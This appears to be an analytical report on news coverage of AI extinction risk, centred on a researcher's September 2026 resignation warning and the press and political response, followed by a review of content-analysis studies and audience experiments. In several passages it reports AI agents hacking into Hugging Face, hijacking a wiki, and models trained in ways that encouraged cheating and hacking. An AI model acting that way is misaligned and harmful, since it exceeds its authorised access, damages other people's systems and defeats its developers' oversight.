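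Erdil's forecast seems to have moved since his earlier appearance. In 2025 he and Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later, and Patel labelled the opening of that episode "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean quite the same thing, so it is hard to say how far his forecast has moved.

For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo, according to Patel's summary, expects superintelligence.

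## The extinction story of September 2026

When Patel overstated Kokotajlo's view, Kokotajlo corrected him on the spot. Jacob Coxon's warning had already received about 100 million views by the next day, when he appeared on television and had to correct the impression it had left.

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. His job was to make models more capable, not to research safety. Reports of how long he worked at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, according to Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026).

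### From a thread to Congress

Coxon announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September in a thread on X, and the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive feature. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reported that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, also recommended the thread.

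People had reasons to pay attention that week. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Reuters had just revealed that a swarm of them had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on the day Coxon resigned.

Coxon appeared on NBC, CNN and Fox News on 9 September. Anthropic told CNN that it had always been open about AI's risks and that the world would benefit if companies had a lawful, verifiable way to agree on the pace of new releases. Prospect reports that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, and that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god".

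Dario Amodei responded on Saturday 12 September with an essay and an interview on CNN. He wanted the industry to slow down. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, his plan was for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for leading companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for democratic governments to then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. The next day, Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long.

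By 14 September, politicians in both American parties were calling for hearings or a pause, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing. Donald Trump, when asked, said he had no concerns about AI.

Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported more than 100 million views for the thread after 24 hours. The count had passed 150 million by 13 September, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, and 170 million by the time Asianet Newsable covered the story late in the month. More than half of the views therefore came on the first day. A view on X means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can produce several, so these figures don't show how many people read the thread. (Science and Culture gave a figure of just 25 million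 on 11 September, perhaps from an older count.)

### What Coxon said and what the headlines kept

Coxon told NBC that current models pose no significant risk. He told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," and said the worst today's models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. He was extrapolating about a year ahead, to models that might improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. Hubinger posted a second message making a similar point.

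First-day reporters could hardly have included this qualification, because Coxon had not yet made it. The thread described systems that would "soon be superhuman", and Infobae notes that the timing came from the interviews, not the thread. Infobae began its report with the qualification and called it the most important correction to the headline. International Business Times also included it, though under a headline about AI killing us all by 2030. Two weeks later, Asianet Newsable repeated the line about the end of the decade without the qualification.

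Some first-day stories contained errors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* reported that Anthropic wanted to be first to build an "uncontrollable" AI. Coxon had written that Anthropic felt it had to get there first because it thought nobody else would act responsibly. TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, was closer to his argument because it named the race as the cause.

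Coxon also made the story hard to summarise by giving a different date in almost every interview. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* covers his appearance on the BBC, and International Business Times and Infobae report the rest:

| Where he said it | What could happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| X thread | AI could kill everybody, in the belief of those building it | By the end of the decade |
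| Wall Street Journal | Things could be out of control | By the end of 2027 |
| NBC | Models start to become very dangerous | In about a year, though some think six months plausible and it could be two or three years |
| WIRED | A catastrophe, if alignment fails | In the next few years |
| BBC | A strong chance that everybody could die, if progress does not slow | In the "immediate future" |

These statements are about different events, since a model can be dangerous without being out of control, and people could lose control of AI without dying. Combining the earliest date from one interview with the worst outcome from another produces a prediction that Coxon never made. Business Today's headline also left out the condition that the industry doesn't slow down.

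Hubinger's number had a similar problem. He put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade, which runs to 2036, while Coxon's thread was about the end of this decade. An Irish Times headline combined a "10% chance" with 2030, a claim neither man had made. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, a little over four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may well expect more of the risk to come early, but he didn't say so.

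Amodei tried to avoid giving a number. On CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but said a 10% chance sounds like a roll of the dice. He preferred to describe two paths, a right one where the risk is very low and a wrong one where it could be higher than 10%. This is a useful correction because people can influence which path they take, but the two risks still combine into a single number. If the risk were 2% on one path and 18% on the other, and both paths were equally likely, the overall risk would be 10%. To know how worried Amodei was, a viewer would still need to know how likely he thought the wrong path was.

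Amodei's warning about the internet also became simpler as it spread. His essay said that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of" taking over the internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The summary of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* says swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. That fairly reflects the low end of his range, but it changes a claim about what the agents could be capable of into a claim about what could happen.

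Some of the drama came from Coxon himself. He told one interviewer to imagine a million drones suddenly activating all over the world, and told another that it could be "lights out" for humanity. He gave producers both a careful qualification and dramatic sound bites, and they could choose which to repeat.

The qualification can also mislead on its own. A reader who learned only that today's models can't cause extinction might conclude that Coxon had backed down, even though he thought the danger could be a year away.

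### The publicist and the campaign theory

Some commentators suspected from the start that Coxon had received organised help. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) pointed out on 10 September that a junior employee with a little-used account had obtained an exclusive in a national newspaper. Three well-known advocates of AI safety, including Kokotajlo, had reposted the thread within 15 minutes. The 14th person to repost it worked for Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's grant-making organisation. Another of Moskovitz's foundations had given Coxon a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022.

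On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley and politics, reported more direct evidence. It had seen an email in which the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, and two people familiar with the arrangement said the firm was working with him. The firm's clients have included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of extinction talk, so the client list alone doesn't show what the firm wanted.

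On the date of the email, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon answered "Not at all." His denial to The Washington Post was narrower. He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, but acknowledged getting about ten people in a group chat to amplify it. On CNN, according to Infobae's Spanish version of his words, he said that he had drafted the thread with a friend and asked some friends to help it go "a bit viral".

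RedState argues that Baier's question covered the whole rollout and that Coxon's answer was therefore false. That seems right if Coxon knew the firm was booking interviews for him. His statement to the Post could still be true, because DEY. might have offered help once the thread began to spread widely.

DEY.'s involvement would matter more if the firm had known about the resignation in advance. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a copy of Pirate Wires' announcement posted to the forum Free Republic, attributes that claim to one source, who said DEY. had already booked Nate Soares for interviews that overlapped with Coxon going public. RedState repeated the booking as fact. Neither Coxon nor DEY. had answered Pirate Wires' requests for comment when it published.

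Pirate Wires had good reason to publish its investigation, since people judging a campaign for new laws should know who is helping to run it. But, as Asianet Newsable notes, the investigation doesn't show that Coxon's warnings were fabricated. It concerns who arranged his interviews, which has no bearing on the strength of his claims about AI.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offers a version of the campaign theory in which Coxon means what he says. Goertzel objects to the popular story that an engineer took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, and he received his scholarship before he joined an AI company. An effective altruist careers organisation had advised people for years to take jobs at the leading laboratories and change them from within. Coxon also told TIME that he hoped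 to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

This history is a reason not to treat Coxon as a neutral engineer who was persuaded by the evidence. But it doesn't show that anyone told him to resign, since he could have taken the job already worried and had his worry confirmed there. The early reposts are also weak evidence of coordination, because people who work on AI risk would probably have shared such a thread without being asked.

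Organisation doesn't explain the size of the response either. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign can get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole response was manufactured, but a weaker one to Pirate Wires, since a small group can plan the launch of a message that then spreads by itself.

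Townhall quotes a cruder version of the theory, that the operation was meant to win support for Democrats. This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's later appearance on Fox, where he said that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China. Suspicion of the donor, Moskovitz, also fits poorly with his having been an early investor in the company that Coxon had just accused of gambling with people's lives.

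### An overdue warning

Coxon's supporters could reply that insiders had finally said in public what they believed in private. His central claim was about his colleagues' opinions, which a former colleague is well placed to report. Within five days Hubinger and Amodei had confirmed a good part of it under their own names. Coxon also told the BBC that some AI workers were considering buying land because they feared rapid progress might bring instability. Coxon had given up his unvested Anthropic shares, and Hubinger was still working for the company when he described its lack of a plan.

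But "the people building AI" do not all agree. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly told a conference that Coxon's comments were untrue. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". The comparison has some merit, since Coxon's research was on making models more capable, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, whose job is to study alignment.

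Coxon also seems to have revealed little that was new. Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic when Bostrom had made the argument in 2014. Obsolete, which is sympathetic to Coxon, agrees that the message wasn't news to insiders. Coxon's main example, the Hugging Face break-in, had been public since July. So the warning alone can't explain why the story was so big in September 2026. The recent hacks probably explain more, because they gave people something concrete to connect with an old, abstract fear.

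Ball complains in Prospect that journalists barely examined where the claims came from. They did look into Coxon's friends, funders and publicist, but they examined the steps in his argument less often. Anderson Cooper of CNN was an exception, asking how AI could kill everyone. Coxon extrapolated from the Hugging Face agents to ones that could attack critical infrastructure and build biological weapons. To explain how software could do this, he pointed out that people can already connect ChatGPT to the lights in their homes, and told viewers to imagine connecting it to laboratory robots instead.

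That shows how an AI could act in the physical world, which some viewers may have doubted. It doesn't explain how an AI could kill every last person, which is the step Marcus questions. NBC's question about what the public should watch for was more useful to viewers. Coxon said to watch whether AI can make itself smarter without human help, which outsiders can at least partly check.

In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) wrote in The Irish Times that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". The Fox News columnist admitted that journalists covering the story had little idea how serious the threat was, and thought the volume of stories had created a sense of crisis.

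### Marketing and distraction

Karl Bode, writing on the same day as the Pirate Wires report, thought the panic served the technology industry. He argued that it made software seem more powerful than it is, prepared the way for laws that would protect the big companies, and distanced executives from their bad choices. This could be true even if Coxon was sincere. Amodei told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic "the most responsible player". The thread had said that neither company was acting responsibly, but also that Anthropic understood the stakes better than OpenAI, so a resignation in protest gave Anthropic something to boast about. Amodei's plan for the leading companies to agree on limits might also make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.

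Bode's best evidence is that nobody had slowed down more than two weeks later. The Fox News column asked why Anthropic and OpenAI didn't slow down on their own if they were so upset. Coxon had already given NBC an answer. If building the technology safely takes ten years and competition allows only two, he said, a company will cut corners. A company that stops alone loses its place without stopping the others. This is a coherent reason to want a law, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue in the meantime.

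The marketing theory explains Amodei's behaviour better than Coxon's or Hubinger's. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would be terrible for business. A company looking for customers would also be unlikely to advertise that it has no plan for controlling its future products. The theory also doesn't explain why Huang and Mark Zuckerberg argued against a broad slowdown.

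Bode's account of Coxon's beliefs is much weaker, and it distorts them more than any of the headlines above did. Bode says Coxon's main concern was that software had already become sentient, escaped human control and begun to consider killing everyone on Earth. But Coxon had told CNN two weeks earlier that current models couldn't cause extinction, and his reported statements don't depend on sentience.

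Others accept that AI is dangerous but think the story drew attention to the wrong dangers. Gary Marcus, quoted in Science and Culture, wrote that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Ball lists harms that don't require superintelligence, including the theft of intellectual property, the energy used by data centres and the power that AI gives to a few companies. Jack Stilgoe and Emily Bender are among the researchers who hold this view.

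The best case for the distraction argument is that public attention is limited and AI is already harming people. A senator who spends an afternoon at a briefing on extinction has less time for a bill on data centres. Marcus also pointed to work he considered constructive, including Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter demanding answers from Altman about OpenAI's recent security lapses.

But those lapses were Coxon's main evidence too. His interviews brought the break-in at Hugging Face to the attention of millions of people who may never have heard of it. An interview about the end of the world also led to an admission about how companies build AI now. When Cooper asked Amodei about AI swarms, Amodei said that developers had mistakenly included training environments that encouraged models to cheat and hack.

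Data centres and copyright gained no such attention from the story. They may have lost some, but neither Ball nor Bode compares the amount of coverage these subjects received before and after 8 September, which would be needed to show a loss.

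## What news coverage contains when it is counted

Researchers measure coverage with content analysis, sorting a sample of texts into defined categories to count and compare them. The results depend heavily on choices they make before reading the articles.

### How content analysis works

Researchers begin by choosing outlets and dates. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI from three American newspapers, and recorded whether each one gave more weight to AI's benefits or to its costs, such as risks and failures:

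| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| All three | 208 | 37% | 46% |

Overall, more articles stress benefits than costs, but only because the business-minded Wall Street Journal supplied nearly half of the articles. Among the rest, 46% stress costs and 34% stress benefits.

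The next choice is what to search for. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news outlets for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" and got 48,201 articles. Some were about Air India, and many others mentioned AI only in passing. To remove both kinds, Piper and Pearman had OpenAI's GPT-4o list each article's three central topics, and kept the article if AI was one of them. That left 8,924, fewer than one in five. A study that kept the passing mentions would describe a very different body of coverage.

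Researchers then write a coding scheme, which defines the categories. More articles fit broad categories than narrow ones, whatever editors think is important. If a scheme has one category for harm to society and another for human extinction, the first will almost certainly contain more articles.

Finally, people or language models apply the scheme. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students record 40 variables for the articles. To check that coders understand a scheme in the same way, researchers have them code the same articles separately and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading for rare subjects. Suppose two coders each mark 5 out of 100 articles at random as mentioning extinction. They will agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), because both say "no" to nearly every article.

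Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The lazy coders would score about 0. If they had read the articles and disagreed on 2% of them, they would score about 0.79 (1 − 2/9.5). The students generally scored above 0.80. A high score means the coders applied the scheme consistently, though the scheme may be a bad one.

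Language models can code far more articles than students can, but their answers vary with the model and the prompt. Piper and Pearman used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to identify the moral of each story, and the odds of finding a cautionary one were about half as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini. Changing the wording and layout of the prompt raised the odds that a model would label an article neutral instead of negative by as much as 65%. Piper and Pearman spread eight versions of the prompt across the articles and adjusted for the differences, but researchers who used only one model and one prompt could not detect them.

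### Three newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues published their study in January 2026, but the articles they studied date from July 2021 to June 2022. They describe the tone as cautious, meaning that the newspapers made few grand promises. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than extravagant expectations, but most articles contained neither. About 57% described AI working well, and 53% described its shortcomings.

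About 90% of the articles focused on the present. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it or "artificial general intelligence" tended to criticise the idea.

This coverage is close to what critics of hype ask for, but it left readers poorly prepared for advances such as ChatGPT, which came out five months after the sample ended. In July 2021 The New York Times wrote of IBM's Watson that "the grand visions of the past are gone". Vicsek and colleagues point out that stories about AI's present limits can lead readers to expect a future much like the present. Still, 41% of the articles compared the future with the present, and most of those expected AI to improve in some respect.

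An article's tone varied widely with whom it quoted. When everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles stressed benefits, compared with 12% when nobody quoted did. People with a stake included university researchers describing their own systems as well as company spokespeople. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone, because a reporter covering a launch will naturally call the developer, while one investigating a failure will call somebody else. Reporters could also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

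### Which risks get reported

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked at English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o summarise each harm that an article mentioned and sort the summaries into seven categories, taken from a collection of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model did well on 300 summaries that the researchers had sorted by hand, with an average F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its finds that are real, and 1 is a perfect score.)

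The final sample had 12,385 articles, all of which reported at least one harm. The table gives the percentage that covered each of four kinds of risk, and one article can count towards several:

| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
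| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

This scheme groups extinction with chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, in a category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. About 20% of the American articles covered that category, but the figure doesn't show how many were about extinction.

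The American articles also differed by politics. Using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found that 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered malicious use, compared with 36.2% from left-leaning ones. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36.1% and 24.9%. It would be easy to conclude that right-leaning outlets worried more about discrimination in the usual sense, but the examples are quite different. Right-leaning outlets objected that Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that training on Wikipedia could bias ChatGPT against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. (The right-leaning group is also small, at about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.)

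*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 27 countries and does give existential risk its own category. It draws on the same news database and the same months as the six-country study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Of its 42,853 articles, 43% are American. GPT-4o found harms in 16,312 of them:

| Category | Share of articles that report harms |
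|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Societal risks rank first partly because the category is broad, covering lost jobs, fraud, election interference, authoritarian governments and damage to journalism. But the economic risks alone appeared in 25.3% of the articles, more than three times the share for existential risk, so the low ranking of existential risk doesn't depend entirely on how the researchers defined the categories.

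The prompt printed in the paper defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because somebody pasted in the wrong definition. The category's name still seems to have been enough for GPT-4o to identify most of the relevant summaries. In a test on 1,060 summaries, it found about 36 of the 38 that human coders had marked as existential, and wrongly added about 12 others. If the rest of the sample is similar, the true share for existential threats is probably a little lower than 7.2%.

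The share also depends on what the researchers divide by. The same articles about existential risk make up 7.2% of those that report harms, but only about 2.8% of all the AI articles collected. Counting individual harms instead of articles gives 3.5%. A commentator could make the subject look prominent or negligible by choosing among these figures, without stating anything false.

### A small share of a large number

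Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 stories about AI in a month and 5% of them, or 50, mention extinction. If the monthly total then grows to 4,000 and the share stays at 5%, 200 stories will mention extinction. A regular reader will notice four times as many, while a researcher who measures shares will report no change. Even if the share fell to 3%, there would be 120 such stories, more than twice the original 50.

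This probably explains some of the disagreement about coverage, because the number of AI stories did surge after ChatGPT. People who say the press writes about extinction much more than it used to are talking about the count, while those who say it writes about extinction instead of present harms are talking about the share. In the example with a constant share, stories that don't mention extinction also grow fourfold, from 950 to 3,800, so a rise in extinction stories doesn't by itself show that they crowded out other stories.

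Neither figure measures prominence. Most of these studies count a front-page warning the same as a remark near the end of a business story, though far more people will remember the warning.

### Panic or hype?

Research from before ChatGPT mostly supports the complaint about hype. Nielsen describes a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies, most of which found growing coverage with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises its 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Most of the reporting was about companies' products and announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Canadian researchers likewise found that their country's established news media quoted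 very few critics. These findings are useful history, but they describe coverage of a technology that most readers had never knowingly used.

The opposing complaint is that journalists frighten people. Nielsen reports that many computer scientists privately object to relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian depictions have far outweighed utopian ones, and quotes Diakopoulos on "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". But the studies Diakopoulos later co-wrote found that existential risk was a small part of the coverage.

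Images in German coverage don't support the complaint about killer robots either. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI articles that six print outlets published in 2019 and in 2022–23, and found that people, not robots, were the dominant subject.

A fair test of whether coverage is panicked also needs a comparison with other news, since journalists often write about things that go wrong. Piper and Pearman attempted this comparison with articles from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles from the same outlets that their filter had rejected. But the 40.8% is a poor measure of how negative other news was, because the published prompts were for rating how each story portrayed AI, even when the story was about something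 else.

The same problem affects Piper and Pearman's explanation of why North American outlets are so cautious about AI. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common there than in outlets from China, India and the Middle East, and adjusting for tone reduced the gap to 5 points. They conclude that most of the difference comes from a general habit of negative reporting. But a story that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for tone may remove much of what they were trying to explain. Their finding that North American coverage is more negative is better supported. In the other regions, between 12.8% and 14.7% of AI articles were negative, though the outlets there include the state-owned China Daily.

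The panic complaint is wrong about the typical newspaper story up to late 2024. Roughly two thirds of the North American articles were neutral or positive about AI, and stories about extinction were a small minority everywhere. The complaint could still be right about particular newspapers or weeks. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets covered existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets.

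The complaint that coverage hypes AI is better supported by its choice of sources than by its language. Articles that quote only people with a stake in a product are mostly favourable, but the three American newspapers seldom used extravagant language, and they published some articles criticising hype. Those articles predate ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the newspapers stayed as restrained once chatbots became popular.

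Both complaints are about accuracy, but these studies measure tone and subject. A positive article about software that works and a negative article about a wrongful arrest can both be accurate, so tone alone doesn't show hype or panic. A calm article can also understate AI, as some did shortly before ChatGPT. To test the complaints, researchers would have to check each claim in a sample of articles against the evidence available at the time, then check the predictions again a few years later. They would need to use the same method to count errors that exaggerate AI and errors that understate it.

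### What the samples leave out

For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. For the 27-country study, the share was 26.2%. Newspapers that charge for most of their journalism, like the three that Vicsek and colleagues read, are therefore likely to be underrepresented. Both samples are also entirely in English, including the articles from Japan, Germany and Turkey, and neither includes Latin America.

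Nearly all of this research is about written news. Columbia Journalism Review used an archive of news broadcasts to measure how much attention ChatGPT got on television, but none of the studies above covers television, podcasts or short videos. This is a serious omission because many people hear about AI risk from Joe Rogan or a clip on their phone and may never read a newspaper article about it.

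The samples also end well before the most dramatic events. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyses millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts, but its data end in 2024. The sample in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) ends in November 2023. The most recent data are in a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025), which covers 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025.

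None of these studies is recent enough to include the Hugging Face break-in or Coxon's resignation. Extinction may well have taken up a much larger share of AI coverage in September 2026 than the 2.8% of earlier years, but the studies can't show whether it did, or for how long. Even a new count of newspaper articles would miss much of the discussion, which took place largely on X and television.

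## What coverage does to its audience

Counting articles shows what editors published, but not how it affected readers. A story about extinction could make people consider AI a more important issue (the agenda-setting effect), change what they believe about AI, or change which policies they support. These effects can occur separately. After seeing Coxon on CNN, one viewer might rank AI above inflation among the country's problems and still think extinction very unlikely. Another might put the risk at 10% but oppose a pause because they expect China to carry on. Most experiments measure beliefs, probably because they are the easiest of the three to ask about minutes after someone reads a text.

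### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint about the coverage. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

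Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
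| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four false alarms, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

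The headlines about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They didn't make people think it less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it more capable of that too. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since a catastrophe for all of humanity should rank above a biased algorithm. Perhaps some people rated anything serious highly.

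One result does fit the complaint. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger June experiment found no such fall. A simple average of the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, so a small distraction effect on this measure is still possible, and the paper's title is a little too confident.

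Rating scales are also a weak test of distraction, because a participant can rate every danger an eight. Limited attention matters when people have to choose, for example, which cause to donate to. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, sign a petition for responsible AI development and say which policies they supported, but the main article doesn't include the results. It therefore provides considerable evidence about what participants believed but almost none about what they supported. Participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas people who followed the news in September 2026 saw such stories for weeks.

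### The distraction argument, step by step

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted and disputed in *Big bang, low bar*. Spelled out, the argument behind such appeals goes something like this:

1. Warnings about extinction get a lot of media coverage.
2. Present harms get less coverage as a result.
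3. People who see the warnings become less concerned about present harms.
4. Legislators, regulators and funders then do less about those harms, either because voters care less or because the warnings have distracted the officials themselves.
5. So the harms last longer or do more damage than they otherwise would.

Hoes and Gilardi tested only the third step. If they are right, the case for an effect through public opinion is weaker, but the argument doesn't depend on that route. A minister who has just met three chief executives may put existential risk at the top of the agenda whatever voters think.

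*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from critics' articles and interviews. Its version is entirely about this second route, and none of the effects it describes depends on what ordinary people worry about. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

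Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems. Both points are good, though they show only that critics haven't proved their case. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.)

The evidence on legislators consists mostly of examples. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, so at least one legislature has accepted the distraction argument. But the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance plans can make documented harms less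 visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

To test whether extinction stories affect what governments work on, a researcher could use public records to count how many parliamentary hearings, bills and agency budgets dealt with fraud, bias or data centres before and after a surge of such stories. The count would need a comparison, perhaps with a country where few of these stories ran, because legislators' interests change for many other reasons.

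### Do human-like words change minds?

The dispute over the Associated Press's advice rested on the assumption that describing AI in human terms affects what readers think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested that assumption on Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. They edited published explanatory articles about language models and about recommendation systems (software that suggests what to buy or watch) into two versions each. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

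Before and after reading seven or eight pages, each participant answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people.

The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured both versions having about the same effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They cite two earlier studies that also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on how people judged AI products.

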